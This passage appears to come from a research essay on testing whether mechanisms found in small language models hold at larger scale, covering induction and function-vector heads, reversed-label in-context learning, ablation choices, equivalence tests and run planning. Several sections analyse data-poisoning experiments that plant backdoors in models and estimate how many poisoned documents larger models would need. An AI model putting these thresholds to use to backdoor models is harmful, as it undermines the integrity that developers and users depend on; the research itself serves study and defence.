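In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task and one new question, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the function-vector heads. They removed 1 to 20 per cent of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average.

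Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two removals had similar effects.

The overlap between the two kinds of head complicates this comparison. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But heads at the top of one ranking were usually around the 90th to 95th percentile of the other. Removing the tenth of heads with the highest induction scores can therefore also remove many that help represent the task.

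Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the removals but kept the top 2 per cent of the other kind, about 20 heads in Pythia-6.9B. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

This procedure shows what induction heads contribute on their own, but it does not count the contribution of heads that do both jobs. The induction score, like Trott's measure, also records only where a head attends, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that a measure of this kind missed part of what induction heads do.

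The choice of metric matters even more. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done, the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. This is probably because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, which a model can copy, whereas the answers to many of the test questions aren't in the prompt. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

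The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on architecture and on position in the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with models that gained layers during training or run some layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one, though function-vector heads mattered in all of them. The harm from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from removing induction heads kept increasing over a context of 4,096 tokens.

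### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Many heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. In-context learning continued to improve, unlike in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where it eventually faded.

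Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with other functions, and their induction scores may fall because they attend to more varied things. This would not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also does harm. Preventing induction heads from forming would test the first conjecture more directly, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

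The order of development creates another risk for small experiments. At Pythia's batch size, step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens and step 16,000 after about 34 billion. A compute-optimal model with 160 million parameters trains on only 3.2 billion tokens. If it developed on Pythia's schedule, it would finish training with induction heads but hardly any function-vector heads, and researchers might blame its small size for a difference caused by short training. The comparison within the Pythia family largely avoids this problem because all its models train on the same number of tokens.

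### Reversed labels

Experiments with reversed labels give a model positive reviews labelled "negative" and negative ones labelled "positive", then have it label a new review. The model can follow the examples or keep to the words' usual meaning, and its answer shows which it did.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models 16 labelled examples of each class and scored their answers against the true labels. A model that followed reversed labels would therefore score below 50 per cent on a two-way choice. The smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance. With every label reversed, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, and Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, fell to as low as 31 per cent.

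Even the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like the smaller ones, which makes the general claim about size partly circular. The best evidence for an effect of size comes from PaLM, whose three versions had the same training data and procedure. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, also affected the results. The tuned versions of PaLM never did significantly worse than chance, so they did not follow the reversed labels.

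*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports a similar limit in eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5 per cent of film reviews correctly. With eight reversed examples, it gave the true label 47.4 per cent of the time and the reversed one 52.6 per cent. The reversed examples thus had a large effect, but the model did not follow them consistently.

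The study's main measure, the "semantic override rate", can't support its conclusion that small models are unable to reverse labels. The measure counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can do both, so the reported rate of exactly zero follows from the definition. The test also favoured the labels' usual meaning, because six of the eight models were instruction-tuned and the prompt's instruction to classify the review's sentiment contradicted the reversed examples. Accuracy on sentiment was still falling as the number of examples rose from one to eight.

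Other results suggest no fixed minimum size for learning reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn them in one group of tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also obtained reversed answers on financial sentiment, but this took far more examples than changing a model's persona. On a navigation task, however, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting worked poorly with reversed labels and fine-tuning worked much better.

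Newer models do show the size difference under uniform conditions. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested four Qwen3 base models, which had no instruction tuning, with twelve examples per prompt. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other label. With the usual labels, the examples and the words' meaning favour the same answer, so their contributions R and P add up. With reversed labels they oppose each other:

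usual margin = R + P

reversed margin = R − P

Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives R, and half the difference gives P.

| Parameters | Usual margin | Reversed margin | Examples (R) | Word meaning (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

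When the labels were reversed, the smallest model was almost evenly divided. The largest model's margin of 1.05 means that it favoured the label from the examples by a factor of nearly three. This margin is an average, so many individual answers may still have followed the words' usual meaning. The influence of word meaning was 2.6 times as strong in the largest model as in the smallest. Its share of the usual margin fell from 50 to 42 per cent only because the influence of the examples grew faster.

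Gao and Gao also looked for the components responsible. One candidate is a signal that prompts the model to look up labels once any of them has repeated. It was present at every size, but the effect of adding it showed no steady trend, so it does not explain the difference between sizes. The heads that hold back the influence of word meaning are a better candidate, because their combined effect rose from 1.7 to 4.0 along with the reversed margin. Four models from one family can't show that these heads cause the trend, since many other things also grow with size. The combined effect is also a sum of the effects of removing each head separately, which may differ from the effect of removing them all at once.

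Instruction tuning changed the strengths of R and P but had little effect on the balance between them. In the tuned 4-billion-parameter model, both were about 2.5 times as large, and the reversed margin was only about 0.55. The measurements stop at 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how far the trend continues in much larger models.

### Presence and share

A circuit's presence in a model doesn't determine its share of an effect, which is how much of that effect disappears when researchers remove the circuit. For accuracy,

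share of A = (accuracy − accuracy without A) / (accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

Yin and Steinhardt's results show why a circuit's presence and its contribution to behaviour need separate measurements. Induction scores were similar in models of all sizes and function-vector scores had no clear trend, but the effects of removing the heads changed with size. Researchers who only searched for induction heads would have found them in models of every size and missed this change.

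The numbers in the following table are invented. In every model, circuit A can answer 20 per cent of the test questions. Circuit B can answer more as models grow. Guessing scores zero. The second-to-last column gives A's share if the two circuits answer different questions, and the last column gives it if the questions they can answer overlap at random.

| Parameters | A can answer | B can answer | A's share, different questions | A's share, random overlap |
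|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 2% | 91% | 91% |
| 1 billion | 20% | 10% | 67% | 64% |
| 10 billion | 20% | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| 100 billion | 20% | 60% | 25% | 12% |

Removing A destroys 91 per cent of the ability in the smallest model but much less in the largest, so a team that tests only the smallest could overestimate the effect in the largest. If the circuits answer different questions, removing A from the largest model lowers accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent. If the questions overlap, accuracy falls from 68 to 60 per cent, because B can already answer most of the questions that A can. In that case, the loss in points is also smaller than the 19.6 points lost in the smallest model, although A itself hasn't changed.

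When a task needs two circuits at once, a large share for one doesn't mean that the other is unimportant. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes translation tasks in which one set of heads copies a word's meaning and function-vector heads help to select the output language. Removing either set caused the same drop in accuracy. If both were strictly necessary, each would have a share of 100 per cent.

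The share of behaviour a circuit explains also depends on how broadly researchers define the circuit. Olsson and colleagues suspected that many induction heads in large models match by meaning as well as by exact token. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. Gao and Gao found a similar lookup in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, where heads match a new sentence to earlier ones of the same class and copy their labels. They describe these as, in effect, induction heads that match by class. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, so they could have missed heads that match only by meaning. Literal copying seems to account for little of the few-shot accuracy in the larger models they tested, but induction in the broader sense could account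 for much more.

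## How to check that a mechanism does not depend on scale

Testing a claim of scale independence takes several kinds of experiment, each at more than one model size, because evidence for one of the four premises provides little information about the others. Yin and Steinhardt would have missed the changing role of induction heads if they had removed the heads only from their smallest model.

### Intervening at every size

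Premise 1 is that mechanism M produces the finding in the small model. This premise is worth testing at every feasible model size, since an explanation that fails at a slightly larger size is unlikely to hold at a much larger one. If M depends on a statistic of the training text, researchers can change the text and retrain, as Souly and colleagues did when they inserted poisoned documents into the training data of models of four sizes. If M is a circuit, they can ablate it.

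An ablation method can itself produce a trend with model size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models. In its main task, a prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten other tokens and then the first five again, and the model has to supply the target. The researchers ran the search separately on five sets of prompts, which differed in how common their tokens were. They started with the connections selected for all five sets, added those selected for only one, and measured the gain in accuracy. They ablated all the other connections in three ways, replacing their signals with those from a corrupted prompt, with averages over corrupted prompts, or with zeros.

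| Model | Gain with corrupted signals | Gain with averages | Gain with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12 points | 12 points | −12 points |
| Pythia-160M | 30 points | 40 points | 13 points |
| Pythia-410M | 45 points | 36 points | 0 points |
| Pythia-1B | 51 points | 43 points | 0 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 76 points | 14 points | 0 points |

When the ablation uses corrupted signals, the added connections seem to become six times as important as models grow, but when it uses averages there is no steady trend. With zeros, the larger models almost stopped working whichever connections the researchers kept, so the added ones could make no difference. Researchers who report a trend in an ablation's effect should therefore repeat the ablation with at least one other method. They should also test the same number of randomly chosen components, which in this study gained only 1 to 3 points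 with corrupted signals.

### Outcomes on a single curve

Premise 2 is that nothing M takes as input changes with parameter count. To test it, researchers need runs that vary parameters, training tokens and depth separately, such as the two-by-two design for parameters and tokens. If M's input alone determines the outcome, the results of all runs should fall on one curve when plotted against that input and should spread apart when plotted against a rival cause.

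Souly and colleagues plotted the strength of the backdoor against the number of poisoned documents each model had seen. With 500 documents, the ranges for all model sizes overlapped throughout training. After the same number of poisoned documents, the 13-billion-parameter model had seen about 22 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model trained with the same ratio of data to parameters. If the share of poisoned text were the cause, their curves would have been far apart.

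They also varied the amount of earlier clean text without changing the model's size. They took copies of Pythia-6.9B saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches of only poisoned text. All three acquired the backdoor after about four batches. The researchers gave the copies the same learning rate, because Pythia's own schedule lowers it during training and could have hidden or imitated an effect of clean text.

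A single curve is convincing only if models of different sizes cover overlapping ranges on the horizontal axis. If small models supply all the low values and large models all the high ones, any two quantities that change with size will appear to follow a single curve.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports, for each circuit, the fraction of the model's connections it used and the fraction of its own connections that were common to all five sets of prompts. The correlation between these fractions was 0.96 across all the models together but averaged 0.01 within individual models. Both fractions tend to be lower in larger models, and this difference produced almost all of the correlation across models. Of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, 47 had correlations that disappeared or reversed in the same way.

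Anyone who pools models of several sizes to show that a mechanism causes an outcome can make this error. A regression can avoid it by giving each size its own constant:

y = a(N) + b · x

Here x is the proposed cause, y is the outcome, and a(N) is the constant for models of size N. The slope b now depends only on variation among models or circuits of the same size.

A slope near zero doesn't prove that x has no effect, because x may vary too little within each size. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, circuits used 3.2 per cent of the connections for rare tokens and 2.5 per cent for the most common ones. Deliberately changing x at a fixed size is a better test than relying on its natural variation.

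Parameter count may also be the wrong measure for comparing models. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have similar numbers of possible connections and gave similar results, despite a sixfold difference in parameters. The researchers suspect that how well each model does the task matters most, but say five models are too few to separate the possible causes.

### Measuring conditions and rivals

Researchers can often test premise 3, that M's conditions persist, on models that are already trained. In the copying task, one condition is that the model can do the task. Pythia-70M gave the right token for only 30 to 67 per cent of prompts, depending on how common the tokens were, while the four larger models did so for at least 93 per cent. Comparing circuits across sizes is therefore more reliable from 160 million parameters upwards.

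A condition can vary in strength across model sizes, as long as it stays above the level M needs. To estimate that level, researchers can weaken the condition in one model until the finding disappears. For example, Trott found that attention to the previous token is stronger in larger models. Researchers could reduce this attention weight in steps and record the weight at which copying fails.

Comparing lists of components is a poor way to check whether a circuit persists, because two lists can differ greatly even when the computation is the same. When the 2026 study repeated its search on new prompts of the same kind, 68 to 73 per cent of the connections in Pythia-70M's circuits appeared in all three searches, but only 21 to 27 per cent of those in Pythia-1.4B's did. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts from another search as on the prompts used to find it. The larger model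 seems to have more interchangeable routes, and the search selects among them almost arbitrarily.

A claim that circuits do the same thing also requires a method that could have detected a difference. To check their method, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and their method correctly found two different circuits. They also calculated that the main test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

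Premise 4 is that no other mechanism grows enough to cancel or replace M. To look for a replacement, researchers remove M at each size and measure how much of the behaviour remains above chance. If more remains in larger models, another mechanism is growing. They have to remove M as they described it in the small model. In the 2026 study, removing a whole circuit left at most one correct answer in 225 at every size. This doesn't rule out a replacement, because the search for the circuit included any connection that affected the answer, whichever mechanism it belonged to.

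The effect that remains after ablating M is only a rough measure of a rival's normal role. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that other heads can contribute more when researchers ablate an important one, which makes a rival look stronger than it is in the intact model. Ablation can also damage parts that the rival needs, which makes it look weaker. A rival that works against M may leave no effect once M is ablated. A sign of such a rival is that the total effect shrinks with model size while M's own contribution does not.

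### Equivalence tests

A test can miss a real trend with size when there are too few models or the results are too noisy. Finding no significant trend therefore doesn't by itself show that an effect is independent of size, though researchers often conclude that it does.

Suppose a team measures an effect at 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, with three seeds at each size, and that results from different seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points. The effect is 10 points at 1 billion parameters and seems to fall by 1.2 points for every tenfold increase in size. The standard error of this slope is

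SE = s / √(m · Σ(x − x̄)²) = 2 / √(3 · 2) ≈ 0.82

where s is the standard deviation, m the number of seeds per size, and x the base-10 logarithm of parameter count. The p-value is just under 0.2, so the trend isn't significant. However, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from −2.7 to +0.3. At the lower end, an effect of 10 points at 1 billion parameters would fall to less than 2 points at a trillion.

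An equivalence test requires evidence that there is no important difference. The team first states a tolerance δ, the largest slope it would consider unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true slope is at least δ in either direction. The team can reject it at the 5 per cent level if the whole 90 per cent interval lies between −δ and +δ. If the team would accept a change of 3 points between 1 billion and a trillion parameters, δ is 1 point per tenfold increase. The interval in the example extends well beyond −1, so the team has shown neither that the effect depends on size nor that it doesn't.

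Passing this test takes much more data. Even if the true slope were zero, the team would need about 18 seeds at each size for an 80 per cent chance of passing. With models of 1 million, 100 million and 10 billion parameters, it would need only about five per size, because the slope can be estimated more precisely over a wider range of sizes. Both figures assume that the effect changes along a straight line.

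*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment that compared two training methods by AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection of unfamiliar images. Their scores differed by less than 0.006, but with two runs of each method the experiment failed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.01. Knopov and Shvai calculated that, given how much the runs varied, such an experiment would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of passing would take 12 runs of each method, even if the methods were identical.

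They also explain why a larger test set is no substitute for more runs. If each run has its own test sample, the variance of the measured difference between A and B is

(σ_A² + v_A)/n_A + (σ_B² + v_B)/n_B

where σ² is the variance between training runs, v the variance from the limited number of test items, and n the number of runs. More test items reduce v but leave σ² unchanged. The same formula applies when A is a small model and B a large one. Researchers who can afford only one large run have no way to estimate its σ², so they have to borrow the value from smaller models, which assumes that this variance doesn't depend on size either.

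The tolerance also needs a justification. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe, small models trained to read information from a language model's activations, across ten transformers. It uses a tolerance of 0.03, twice the 0.015 it allows when comparing the results from a model's best layers. For a claim about scale, it makes more sense to derive the tolerance from the largest acceptable error at the target size. The test also has to measure how the difference between the probes changes with model size, because the average over ten models could be close to zero if the difference were positive in small models and negative in large ones.

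### A bound from the poisoning counts

Souly and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation without a statistical test. At both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the number needed, T, lies somewhere between. Suppose it follows a power law, T = c · N^k. It can't have changed by more than a factor of 2.5 while model size grew by a factor of 21.7, so

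|k| ≤ ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30

A model 100 times the size of a 13-billion-parameter model could therefore need anywhere from about a quarter to about four times as many documents (100^0.30 ≈ 4), or from about 25 to almost 1,000 documents.

Even at the upper limit, the number of documents needed grows far more slowly than it would if it were a fixed share of the training text, in which case a model trained on 100 times as much text would need 100 times as many documents. The experiment is thus much better evidence against a fixed share than for an exactly constant number. Runs with 150 and 200 documents at both ends of the size range could narrow the estimate. If the threshold lay between 100 and 150 at both sizes, the limit on the exponent would drop to 0.13, and the larger model would need at most 1.8 times as many documents.

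The bound does not account for uncertainty in the results at 100 and 250 documents, although each setting had only three runs. Even when all three runs succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. However, perplexity in these runs rose by more than four times the amount required for success, which is reassuring.

The calculation also assumes that training data grow in proportion to N, as they did in the main series, so the exponent combines the effects of model size and training data. The additional runs with half and double the text varied the ratio of training tokens to parameters (D/N) only from 10 to 40. A threshold proportional to (D/N)^0.66 could have stayed between 100 and 250 documents in all of Souly and colleagues' runs, but it would reach about 3,200 documents at Apertus's ratio of about 1,900.

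The most important assumption is that the same power law continues. If a different mechanism takes over above 13 billion parameters, the number of documents could rise or fall to any value, and the bound would not apply. More measurements below the size where the mechanism changes would make the estimate of k more precise, but would not reveal the coming change.

An exponent can also change gradually. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much poisoned text worsens a model's predictions on clean text, rather than whether a backdoor succeeds. In their language models, the damage grew approximately as a power of the poisoned share, but the exponent drifted during training and rose with model size. They also solved a simplified regression problem in which the exponent depends on the amount of data. For one setting of how often extreme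 values occur in the data, the exponent is 0.6 when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and 1.33 when examples are plentiful. Doubling the poisoned share therefore multiplies the damage by about 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

### Planning the runs

A good plan is to tune each size separately, because small models need more tuning, and to repeat the best settings with several seeds. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes instead of many similar ones. With three sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the middle one does not affect the fitted slope, but it can reveal that the trend is curved. They also derive a way to divide a compute budget, with many runs at the smallest size, where each takes little compute, and fewer near the middle, where errors affect the extrapolation least. They have not yet tried this division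 in practice.

Before the largest run, researchers should write down what they expect and what result would count against it. The prediction is most useful if a rival explanation implies a different result. In the poisoning case, suppose a team has trained only the 600-million-parameter models and found a threshold between 100 and 250 documents. A single run at 13 billion parameters with 500 poisoned documents can then test whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters. The 500 will be enough if the number matters, but not if the share matters, because the larger model would then need between about 2,200 and 5,400.

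Lourie and colleagues did something close to this when they kept their largest models for the final test of their scaling law. A written prediction also helps prevent researchers from changing the outcome measure or the fitting method after seeing the result. It partly answers the objection from König and colleagues that experiments on small models can't establish their own validity at scale, since the largest run then serves as a check, at least up to its own size.

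### Public models for these tests

The Pythia models are the most convenient public series for such tests. They range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same public text. Their developers released many copies saved during training, along with the code and optimizer states needed to resume it. The four sizes that Trott studied, up to 410 million parameters, also come in versions trained with nine different seeds. The table gives the shapes of five of the models.

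| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 4,300 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 1,900 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 730 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 300 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 210 |

The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers and heads, so comparing them comes close to isolating width. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models have the same width but different depths, although the number of heads changes too. Every model saw the same amount of text, so the number of training tokens stays fixed as parameter count changes, but the ratio of tokens to parameters does not. Separating the effect of parameter count from the effect of that ratio requires new training runs.

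Costs vary greatly by type of test. The dollar figures below are rough conversions at about $2 per GPU-hour and $1 per 10^18 operations, the rates implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4. Less efficient training would cost more.

| Test | Largest model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token, four sizes with nine seeds each (Trott) | 410 million | Run on a laptop |
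| Circuit searches in five models (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) | 1.4 billion | 736 GPU-hours, or $1,500 |
| One resumed training run of 300 steps with poisoned text (Souly and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 operations, or $26 |
| 72 new models at four sizes with poisoned text (Souly and colleagues) | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^23 operations, or $250,000 |

Resuming a run for 300 steps takes about 1/500 of the compute of training the same model from the start, so this is a practical way to test interventions on the training data in models with several billion parameters. It can't replace complete runs if the effect depends on what a model learns early in training.

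Other public collections are useful for particular steps. The MultiBERTs include 25 versions of one model trained with different seeds, which is enough to estimate the variance between runs at that size. Researchers can measure a mechanism's conditions or ablate its components in the many open models larger than Pythia-12B. But König and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose the training data mixture, even for open models. Without knowing the mixture, researchers can't check whether a data statistic stayed the same.
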